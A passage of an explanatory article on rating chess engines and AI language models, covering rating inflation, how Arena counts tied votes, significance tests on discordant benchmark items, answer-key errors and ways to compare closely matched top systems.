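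Kominek disagreed, concluding that inflation "does not apply" to lists like CCRL's. Human ratings can drift because organisers update them a little after each event, and players bring points into the pool or take them out. CCRL instead calculates all the ratings on a list together, from all its games. Kominek also concluded that blitz ratings spread further apart because fast games are more sensitive to differences between engines.

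The 2018 figures support Kominek's explanation. The slow ratings of all five engines lie within about 8 points of a straight line on which each 100 points of blitz rating corresponds to 82 points of slow rating. The two lists would agree at a rating of about 2890, and the difference between them would grow steadily above that. On this line, an engine with a blitz rating of 3792 would have a slow rating of about 3630, which is close to Stockfish 17.1's actual slow rating. The match may be partly luck, because CCRL has since changed its rating scale and both time limits.

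Sensitivity can therefore explain most of the 200 points that puzzled De Billoëz. It also explains why Stockfish has a lower rating in slow games, even though extra time makes it play better. Its opponents get extra time too, and they draw against it more often.

But Kominek went too far in ruling out inflation. The 2024 rescaling inflated Stockfish's rating by about 50 points without improving the engine. New games also change the ratings of old engines. In the thread *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025), Modern Times suggested comparing today's slow list with the one from ten years ago to see how far engines without new versions had moved.

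Games between the two pools would help settle the question. Testers could match an engine with blitz time against one with slow time, much as SSDF's testers linked old and new computers by playing them against each other. Kominek said CCRL's testers had so far shown no interest in doing this.

### Why 3600 is not a human rating

The 800-point gap between Magnus Carlsen's rating of about 2800 and Stockfish's 3600 doesn't measure how much stronger Stockfish is, because the two ratings come from pools of players that hardly ever play each other. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

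Older matches between humans and computers provide some evidence, but for much weaker engines. The thread *CCRL scaling versus human player* includes an argument that an engine rated 2700 by CCRL would have a rating above 2800 from FIDE, the international chess federation. One example is the 2006 match in which Deep Fritz 10, rated 2830 by CCRL, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Kramnik had several advantages, including months of practice against a copy of the program.

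A point may not be worth the same on the two scales, so adding 100 points to every engine's rating would not solve the problem. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, Kaufman says engine ratings are known to overstate differences in human terms. Rating lists can also disagree. CEGT, another group of testers, uses a rating program that works much like ordinary Elo. Before CCRL rescaled its lists, Kaufman noted in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that the two groups' ratings agreed at around 3500, but that CCRL's were some 200 to 250 points higher for engines about as strong as good amateur players.

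A material handicap could make games between engines and humans close enough to measure. rebel13.nl describes 6,000 games in which Stockfish 11 started without a knight against 30 engines. With this handicap, Stockfish was about as strong as engines rated 2700, and the page infers that most grandmasters would lose to it. This assumes that a 2700 engine rating represents the same strength as a 2700 human rating, which is the point in question. Only games between the handicapped engine and grandmasters could test that assumption.

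### What a published gap supports

Rating lists rank engines most reliably when the engines are far apart in strength. The five engines in the 2018 comparison finished in the same order on CCRL's two lists and on three CEGT lists with different time limits. The gap between first and last ranged from 180 to 236 points, depending on the list.

The ranking order is less reliable when engines are close. Between late 2025 and September 2026, CCRL restarted its Chess324 list from scratch with a stronger field. On the old list, the engine Integral 7 was 14 points ahead of KomodoDragon 3.3. On the new one, according to Banks, it is 9 points behind, although neither engine has changed. The gap between Obsidian 16 and KomodoDragon fell from 57 points to 32.

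The rating gap between engines can depend as much on the starting position as on the engines themselves. Kominek compared the ten highest-rated engines in his collection with twelve that were about 160 points weaker overall. When he calculated the gap separately for each Chess324 position, it ranged from 84 to 245 points. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating the two groups. Some of this range must be chance, because the games were split among 324 positions, leaving only a small share for each.

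Readers can therefore use a published gap to judge which of two engines is stronger in a particular pool, at a stated speed and from stated openings, if the gap is well outside the margin of error. Stockfish's 29-point lead over KomodoDragon on the blitz list is large enough. Readers can't use that lead to work out how far ahead Stockfish would be in slower games or from other positions, and they can't derive the 16-fold time ratio estimated for versions 17 and 14 from any such list. Banks advises readers to consult other lists too, which is the easiest way to check whether a lead holds under different conditions.

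## What does a tie between two AI answers mean?

People rate AI language models much as they rate chess engines, by calculating ratings from head-to-head contests. The rules of chess determine who won, but someone has to judge which of two AI answers is better. That judge may call a tie because they see no difference, dislike both answers or can't tell which is better. A tie can therefore depend on the request and the judge as well as on the models.

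The best-known site for such comparisons is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, whose names are hidden until the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ratings only if visitors cast them before seeing the names. Arena has collected more than 5.5 million votes for text, according to Gostev's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). Researchers often replace the visitor with a *judge model*, a language model that compares the two answers, because this is much cheaper.

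### How Arena counts ties

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists four possible votes: one for each model, "tie" and "both bad". Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both bad", so more than a third had no winner.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which does not allow for ties, so it needs a rule for them. Early leaderboard code, quoted in a reply to ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?*, gave each model half a win for either kind of tie vote. Arena appears to do the same in 2026. The ranking software LMArena released in late 2025 contains only the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features such as an answer's style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the site has logged every change of method since July 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog*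 (2026) shows no change in how the site counts ties up to late October 2026.

*CoArena* (2026), which describes a similar system for AI agents, justifies counting "both bad" as a tie on the grounds that the vote is about quality and expresses no preference between the two answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, gives "both bad" the same value as a loss. Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes sense for comparing the two, but it doesn't show whether either is any good. Two models that always satisfy users can have the same rating gap as two that never do.

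In the same forum thread, another poster suggested counting "both bad" as a win for a human over both models. This would give the ratings an outside standard, but that standard might change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* found that "both bad" votes had become more common. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the site's design, it attributes the rest of the rise to pickier voters, but the rest would also include the effect of any change in the prompts that the study failed to measure. Gostev looked only at contests between the top 25 models, where the "both bad" share fell from 17–20% to about 9% as models that reason before answering arrived. The two trends are compatible, because better models keep entering the top 25.

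Since May 2026, Arena's ratings have also included votes that cannot be ties. To collect them, the site turns a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into contests and discards those in which the user skips the vote. If 36% of ordinary votes have no winner, counting them as half-wins shrinks the rating gap between two closely matched models by about 36%. As votes that cannot be ties become a larger share of the data, the gaps should widen, other things being equal, even if no model changes.

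A tied vote is also different from a tied rank. Arena calls two models tied when uncertainty in their ratings makes their possible ranks overlap. More votes can separate the models' ranks, but they won't make tied votes less common.

### Do ties show that two models are equal?

In Elo's system, a tie moves two ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues questioned whether ties should have this effect when rating language models. They suspected that ties mostly reflect the request. Almost any model can name the capital of France, so a tie on that question gives little information about how far apart two models are.

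Tang and colleagues tested this on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on answers that used web search (SearchArena) and 30,000 on questions about images (VisionArena). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie whenever the two models' expected scores were within a margin they had tuned on the first 5% of the votes. They then repeated the procedure without updating the ratings after ties, but still predicted every vote, including the ties.

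They used four rating systems. Two of them, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, also track how uncertain each rating is. The table shows the share of correct predictions on two of the data sets and the relative gain averaged across all three.

| Rating system | SearchArena, ties counted | SearchArena, ties skipped | VisionArena, ties counted | VisionArena, ties skipped | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
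| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% | 0.5% |

Skipping ties nearly always helped slightly. For Bradley-Terry on SearchArena, it added one correct prediction per hundred. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from making fewer updates. None of the systems predicts votes well, since always guessing the most common result would be right 33% to 40% of the time.

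Tang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely as usual on requests rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, which have a definite answer. Ties were about as common as usual at most other levels, but rarer on the most subjective requests. The rating gap between the models had little effect on ties, which were noticeably rarer only in the 10% of contests with the largest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

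The link between ties and easy requests is plausible but modest. If 35% of votes are normally ties, a ratio of 1.37 raises the share to 48%, so voters would still pick a winner on more than half of the easiest requests. A single model also produced the difficulty ratings, and the paper reports no check of them against human ratings.

A standard tie model also predicts a weak link between tie rates and rating gaps. Suppose equally strong systems tie 35% of the time. Davidson's model, which has a parameter for ties, then predicts a tie rate of 33.7% when one system is twice as strong as the other, and 31.8% when it is three times as strong. Those rates are 0.96 and 0.91 times the rate between equals, similar to the figures for the largest gaps in the data. Tang and colleagues are right that a single tie is poor evidence of equality, but a standard tie model already implies this. Such a model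 does not account for some requests producing more ties than others.

Lee's result from Arena votes seems to be the opposite. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, those with smaller margins had more ties (a correlation of −0.575). But Lee compared averages over hundreds of votes, whereas Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, which are much noisier. A weak tendency in single votes can produce a strong correlation between averages.

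### Skip ties or model them?

The gain from skipping ties may have little to do with what ties mean. Elo ratings never settle completely, because each result moves them by a step whose size is set by a fixed constant, K. When 35% of votes are ties, counting them as half-wins shrinks the rating gap between two closely matched models by 35%, but it shrinks the random movement of their ratings by only about 19%, so the gap is harder to distinguish from noise. Making K 35% smaller would restore the ratio of gap to noise without discarding any votes.

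The results fit this explanation, since Elo gained most and the two systems that adjust their steps to the uncertainty gained least. Skipping random votes does not test it, because that changes neither the gap nor the noise. Rerunning the experiment with several values of K would show whether the explanation is correct. If it is, the finding matters less for Arena's leaderboard, because Arena fits its ratings to all the votes together.

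TrueSkill gained the least from skipping ties, and it is the only one of the four systems with a built-in model of them. That is weak evidence that a good tie model makes skipping unnecessary. Two other studies support modelling ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) let the tendency to tie depend on which two models meet, and this fitted Arena's votes significantly better. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of 1.8 million Arena votes, tried a correction with four to six extra parameters. The correction predicted new votes better, mostly because it modelled ties, but it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

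That correction was mainly intended for related models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided as Arena's ratings imply, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as lopsided. The study's explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters decide based on those. Something similar happens when chess engines play related engines. A developer therefore can't rely on the difference in Arena ratings to predict how often a new version will beat the old one.

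Lee recommends caution about leaving out ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model lowers the estimated margins of the most closely matched pairs, so results from a study that drops ties represent the best case for telling two models apart.

### Every request is a different starting position

Unlike chess starting positions, which organisers choose, Arena requests come from users, and the same pair of models rarely gets the same request twice. The mix of easy and hard requests therefore affects the rating gap.

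Suppose one model wins 50% of votes, ties 20% and loses 30% on demanding requests, and ties every vote on easy ones. If all the requests are demanding, its score is 0.60 and the Elo gap is 70 points. If half are easy, the score falls to 0.55 and the gap to 35 points, although neither model has changed. The win-to-loss ratio is 1.7 in both cases.

This example favours the ratio, because real voters often pick a winner on easy requests too. If both answers are correct, they may choose the one with the nicer wording or layout. Skipping ties does not remove these votes, which pull the ratio towards 1 when the models are equally good at presentation and can reverse it when the weaker model is better at it.

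When chess testers get too many draws, they choose harder positions, and Arena can do the same with prompts. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a separate leaderboard for the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends them for comparing the strongest models. As with unbalanced chess openings, the gap measured on these prompts may not hold for everyday ones.

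### How many ties can a ranking survive?

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how ties affect rankings by adding artificial ones. They used a standard measure of text similarity to compare the outputs of five systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. They then turned a growing share of the comparisons into ties, with 1,000 trials at each level. Even when half the comparisons were ties, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score.

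The result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. Artificial ties occur at random, so they shrink all the gaps in the same proportion and don't change the true order, whereas real ties are more common on some requests than on others. The systems were also older and further apart than today's leading models, and Levtsov and Ustalov found that the result depended on how close the systems were and on the number of comparisons.

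Another of their experiments shows that ties can shrink the measured gaps between systems without changing the ranking much. They compared nine programs that label comments as toxic or harmless. Because there were only two possible labels, 88% of comparisons were ties. The Bradley-Terry ranking still agreed closely with the ranking by accuracy (correlation 0.93). But the highest-rated program was only about 55 Elo points above the lowest-rated one, which made more than twice as many errors.

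Ties also produce results that look contradictory. A judge may call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and then prefer A to C. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) treat such patterns as signs of unreliable judging, along with cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They had 20 models answer 80 questions, each in its original wording and four paraphrases, and used two judge models to compare every pair of answers. For each category of question, they kept the half of the wordings that produced the fewest contradictions.

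Filtering brought the rankings slightly closer to Arena's, though not in every category. The average correlation rose from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with a smaller judge called M-Prometheus.

However, a consistent judge can also produce the pattern with two ties. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, each difference may fall below Rao and Kupper's threshold of perception while their sum exceeds it. The filter counts this as a contradiction, so it may discard sound judgments along with bad ones.

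Huang and colleagues also applied Davidson's model, but only as a supplementary check. Their main results count ties as half-wins, so they do not show which way of handling ties is better.

### When the judge cannot tell

Some ties arise because the judge has no way to express a preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model scored answers one at a time and used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. In a matched set of pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Another 3,662 pairs had tied on scores even though one answer was better by a reference standard. When the judge compared these answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Most of those ties therefore came from the scoring method, not from equally good answers.

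A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Huang and colleagues showed the judge, M-Prometheus, each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts conflicted, they had it score the answers separately and recorded equal scores as a tie. Such a tie may mean only that the judge couldn't reliably choose between the answers.

A more serious problem arises when the judge cannot check the answers, as when someone who doesn't know the necessary mathematics compares two long proofs. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 80 of 100 hard requests and model B to the other 20, but the judge can check the answers to only a fifth of the requests. On the rest, the judge can declare a tie or guess.

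| What the judge does | A wins | Ties | B wins | Elo gap | Win-to-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every answer | 80 | 0 | 20 | 241 | 4 |
| Checks a fifth, ties the rest | 16 | 80 | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| Checks a fifth, guesses the rest | 56 | 0 | 44 | 42 | 1.3 |

The judge's limits cut the Elo gap from 241 points to 42 whether the judge declares ties or guesses, and more votes from the same judge would only measure the 42 more precisely. Declaring ties preserves the win-to-loss ratio, while guessing hides the problem because the record shows no ties. In practice, the win-to-loss ratio would probably also be too low, because the answers a judge can check tend to be for easier requests, on which the models are closer.

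A low tie rate does not prove that a judge can tell the answers apart. Arena found that voters in its converted chat sessions favoured the model on the left, and it now corrects for this. We would expect this bias if some people voted without a real preference, though it could have other causes.

Direct evidence on how well judges agree about very hard tasks would help to separate these cases, but most of the available evidence is indirect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, the set of 80 questions that Huang, Sun and Yang also used, were notably more robust. The study suggests that this is because MT-bench has expert judges and carefully written questions. It did not find that human judges were systematically more or less robust than judge models, so replacing one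 with the other would not solve the problem by itself. When a request has a checkable answer, evaluators can avoid the problem by using an answer key instead of a judge.

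## How can two AI systems near the top of a test be compared?

When two systems answer the same questions and are marked against an answer key, each question works like a game. A system wins if it is right and the other is wrong, and the two tie if both are right or both are wrong. Statisticians call the questions that only one system gets right *discordant items*. Two systems near the top of a test produce few of them.

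### A lead of one percentage point

Suppose system A scores 97% and system B scores 96% on a test of 500 questions. A has 485 right answers and B has 480. Their answers might line up like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 470 | 15 |
| A wrong | 10 | 5 |

A's lead comes entirely from the 25 items on which the two systems' results differed, which A won by 15 to 10. The 475 ties provide no evidence about which system is better.

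McNemar's exact test gives the probability (the p-value) that two equally good systems would split the discordant items at least this unevenly. For such systems, each discordant item is like a coin toss. In 25 tosses, there is a 21% chance of 10 heads or fewer and the same chance of 10 tails or fewer, so the p-value is about 0.42. Two equal systems would therefore often produce a lead as large as A's. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the general formula, which doubles the chance of a count no higher than the smaller one. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a quicker approximation, which also gives 0.42 here.

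The same two scores can give different p-values, so readers also need the discordant counts, which are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right. If A had answered every question that B got right, the split would have been 5 to 0 and the p-value 0.06. If the systems had never missed the same question, the split would have been 20 to 15 and the p-value 0.50.

Large differences in score can also come from very few items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and causes one new failure. The score rises by 35 percentage points, and the p-value for this split of 8 to 1 is 0.04. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a real comparison in which GPT-4o-mini led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 14.3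 percentage points on one set of German questions, with a p-value of 0.39. Both figures fit a split of 8 to 4 over 28 questions. The researchers did not test some other sets, which had fewer than five discordant items. This was sensible, because even a split of 5 to 0 is not significant at the 5% level.

As with draws in chess, adding questions that both systems get right or both get wrong would shrink A's percentage-point lead without changing how the remaining questions split between them. If the systems differ on 25 of 500 questions and A leads by one percentage point, the standard error of that lead is about √25/500, or one percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 3 points.

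### When the answer key is wrong

A few errors in the answer key could reverse the order of A and B. Suppose A's answer to a question matches the key, but the key is wrong and B's answer is correct. Correcting the key takes a point from A and gives it to B. Three such corrections would turn 15 to 10 into 12 to 13, and three errors in 500 questions is only 0.6%.

Most errors in the answer key do less harm, because both systems gave the same answer and correcting the key changes their scores equally. To find out which system is ahead, an evaluator therefore needs to recheck only the 25 discordant items, plus any of the five that both missed with different answers, rather than all 500 questions. The checkers should not know which system gave which answer.

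Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a good system can reach, so scores may level off below 100%, as Epoch AI notes. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer will score 98%. A score well above that would suggest the system had learned the wrong keys, perhaps because the test was in its training data.

Errors in the answer key change what a one-point lead means. If system A scores 97% and system B scores 96% on a test with a perfect key, A makes three errors in every hundred questions and B makes four, so B fails a third more often. If two of the errors counted against each system are really errors in the key, A makes one real error and B makes two, so B fails twice as often.

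### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both got full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

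Other systems soon matched the perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did.

The scores cannot rank these six systems. If we count each problem as right or wrong, any two systems tied on all six problems. The calculation used earlier for a run of draws shows, with 95% confidence, that two such systems would differ on fewer than 39% of similar problems. One system might therefore solve every Olympiad problem while another fails on more than a third. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 problems, all of them tied.

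The conditions differed too. Xiaohongshu said that it had banned human intervention and that the contest's organisers had graded its solutions, whereas Das ran his own test and posted the results on LinkedIn.

### One scale for questions and systems

*Item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams, treats a question much like an opponent with a rating. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is

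expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the question and α (alpha) is a slope. The system has an even chance when C equals D. With a steep slope, its chances change quickly around that point. Elo's formula has the same shape, but with one fixed slope for all games. Epoch AI applies its version to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

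The theory gives another reason to look at discordant items. Suppose A and B answer a question independently, with capabilities C_A and C_B. The chance that only A is right, divided by the chance that only B is right, is

e^(α(C_A − C_B)).

The difficulty cancels out, much as the opening's advantage did in the game-pair measure in chess. So if all the questions have the same slope, easy and hard ones have the same expected ratio of A's wins to B's. Questions near the systems' own level are more often discordant, so they give a better estimate of that ratio.

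A total score is much less useful for comparing systems near the ceiling. Epoch AI gives the reasoning test ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. On these figures, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and one with 150 about 72%, a difference of 47 percentage points. A model at 165 should score 98.4% and one at 175 should score 99.8%, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points for the same 10-point gap in capability.

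If a system gets everything right, its best-fitting capability is infinite, like the strength of a chess player who wins every game. To avoid this, Epoch AI treats a score of 100% as 99.9%, which corresponds to a capability of about 178 on ARC-AGI's curve. Using 99% instead would give about 167, so for a system with no other results, the choice of cut-off would change the estimate by about 11 points. Epoch AI reduces this problem by rating only models that score between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks.

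When few models do well on a new benchmark, its difficulty is uncertain, and Epoch AI thinks it probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. This makes the strongest models hard to compare, because older tests are too easy to separate them.

### How uncertain is the top?

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks in this way. The version described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI gives these figures for the leading models as of 1 September 2026:

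| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The four models are within 1.4 points of each other, and each interval is about 6 points wide. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the gap between first and fourth equals about five weeks of progress, and the width of each interval equals roughly five months.

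However, the overlap makes the order look more uncertain than it is. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models, so all four share some of the uncertainty, and that part would cancel out in the difference between any two. A 90% interval for the difference would be more useful for comparing them.

The wide intervals are only partly due to a shortage of hard tests. Models further from the fixed points also have wider intervals. GPT-5.1, which is less than half a point from GPT-5, has an interval only 2.3 points wide.

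### Harder tasks near the limit of ability

Chess testers choose openings near the border between a draw and a win. For AI models, the equivalent is a set of tasks that they complete about half the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, regularly replaces the easier tests in its Intelligence Index. According to The Decoder, the January 2026 revision lowered the top score from 73 to 50. The leading models were still close together, with GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48.

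Removing easy questions widens the gap between two scores without making it more certain. If an evaluator deletes 400 of the 470 questions that A and B both answered correctly, their scores become 85% and 80%. A's lead grows from one point to five, but the questions that only one system answered correctly still split 15 to 10, and the p-value is still 0.42.

Adding hard questions helps because it produces more discordant items, which only one of the two systems answers correctly. A test with 50% ties needs only a tenth as many questions as one with 95% ties, if system A wins the same share of the discordant items on both.

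Hard tasks are expensive to write, so the tests that contain them are often short. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and computer administration, has 66 tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 59% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 52%. The difference equals fewer than five tasks. If each model had tried each task once, even a lead of five tasks could not have been significant at the 5% level, no matter how many tasks only one of the models solved.

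Hard tests also become easy quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of mathematics problems.

Models are less likely to reach the maximum score on tests of long tasks, since evaluators can keep making the tasks longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scale predicted time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms. The ten best models in that study were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale, which corresponds to a factor of two in task length under the fitted formula. Two models with nearly equal scores on such a scale may therefore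 differ considerably in the length of task they can complete.

According to Epoch AI, 5 points on its current index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, the interval for Claude Fable 5 spans a factor of about 2.4 in task length. METR and Epoch AI have since built MirrorCode, which Epoch AI describes as a test of the largest software project that AI can complete on its own.

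### The same tasks and the same tools

Giving both systems the same questions is the easiest remedy to copy from chess, and it makes the paired test possible. But AI models often work through software that lets them run commands or edit files, and this software also affects the results.

Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 59% and Sol scored 40%. When the models worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding program, Astra scored 56% and Sol scored 37%. The gap was 19 points both times because the change of software lowered each model's score by three points. Comparing Astra's 56% in Codex with Sol's 40% in the Intelligence Index would have given a gap of 16 points.

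Testing two models in the same software can still be unfair, because the software may suit one model better than the other. For its coding index, Artificial Analysis tested Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and both scored 62. This compares two products, each combining a model with its maker's tools. To compare the models themselves, an evaluator could run both models in both programs and report all four results.

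### Repeated runs and rare failures

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run may miss a rare failure. Suppose one system fails once in 100 attempts and another once in 1,000. If each answers 500 questions once, we would expect 5 failures from the first and 0.5 from the second, a difference of a few items. Over ten runs, the expected totals would be 50 and 5, a difference that is very hard to explain by luck.

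Repeating the same questions is not a substitute for adding new ones. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each of the 40 physics questions in CritPt v2 five times. The 200 answers reduce the effect of luck on each model's result for those questions, but they do not show how the model would do on 160 different questions.

Artificial Analysis also has an agent test in which a model gets credit for a task only if all five of its runs succeed. If the runs are independent and the tasks equally hard, a model that succeeds on 99% of runs passes 95% of tasks, and one that succeeds on 97% passes 86%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 9. The rule is useful for people who need a reliable system, but it treats one failure in five runs the same as five failures. Counting failed runs gives more information about the gap.

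The document-reading test GDP.pdf applies a similar rule to each answer, which passes only if it meets every criterion on a list. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives pass rates of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents. If each answer had to meet about 13 independent criteria, Astra would need to meet about 92% of them to reach its pass rate, and Fable about 90%. A seven-point lead might therefore come from a two-point difference on individual criteria.

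### Handicaps in tokens, time and money

Evaluators can measure the gap between two chess engines by the ratio of thinking times at which they score equally. They can compare AI models the same way, using tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), time or money.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the September 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, but they can still be compared by the tokens and money they used. At the settings that produced those scores, Fable generated 78,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. The cost was $7.63 for Fable and $3.26 for Astra. Fable therefore used about 2.9 times as many tokens and cost about 2.3 times as much.

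Companies set the price of a token, so a cost ratio can change without any change in ability. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same article reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Buyers need that ratio, but it reflects both the model's efficiency and OpenAI's pricing.

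Even if two models never reach the same score, their results may put a lower limit on the handicap. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Assuming that less time would not have improved Sol's score, Sol needs more than 75 minutes to match Astra, or more than about 1.9 times as long. The results set no upper limit, because Sol might never reach 72.6%.

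A limit on tokens can also make an easy test useful again. If two systems score 97% with unlimited tokens, an evaluator can set the same limit for both and lower it until they miss more questions, much as faster chess games produce fewer draws. The result will show which system does better under that limit, but it may not show which would do better on harder questions with no limit.

### Direct contests between models

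When a fixed test runs out of hard questions, two systems can still be compared in direct contests, because the difficulty rises with the opponent. In Artificial Analysis's AA-3D, models build interactive three-dimensional scenes, and human graders compare them without knowing which model made each one. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1271. On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point gap gives Astra an expected score of 0.57.

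Such contests have no maximum score, but they depend on graders, who may not notice the differences between two excellent scenes. Games with fixed rules don't require a judge. Two models could play each other at chess from unbalanced openings, swapping sides, and evaluators could use all the methods engine testers have developed. But the result would measure skill at chess, and most people who compare language models want to know about other skills.

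### Equal accuracy, different guessing

Two models with the same accuracy may behave very differently when they do not know an answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, both at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

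Suppose two models each answer 75% of the test's 3,000 questions correctly, but the first has a hallucination rate of 59% and the second 4%. Of the remaining 750 questions, the first answers about 440 wrongly and the second about 30. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The first model, which guesses more often, would score about 60, and the second would score 74.

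Guessing can also create a lead between systems that know the same amount. Suppose two systems both know the answers to the same 480 of 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. One leaves the other 20 blank and scores 96%. The other guesses, gets about five of them right, and scores 97%. A and B had the same scores in the first example, but here the discordant items would split about 5 to 0. An evaluator who records blank answers separately from wrong ones would see the cause.

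### Why one number is not enough

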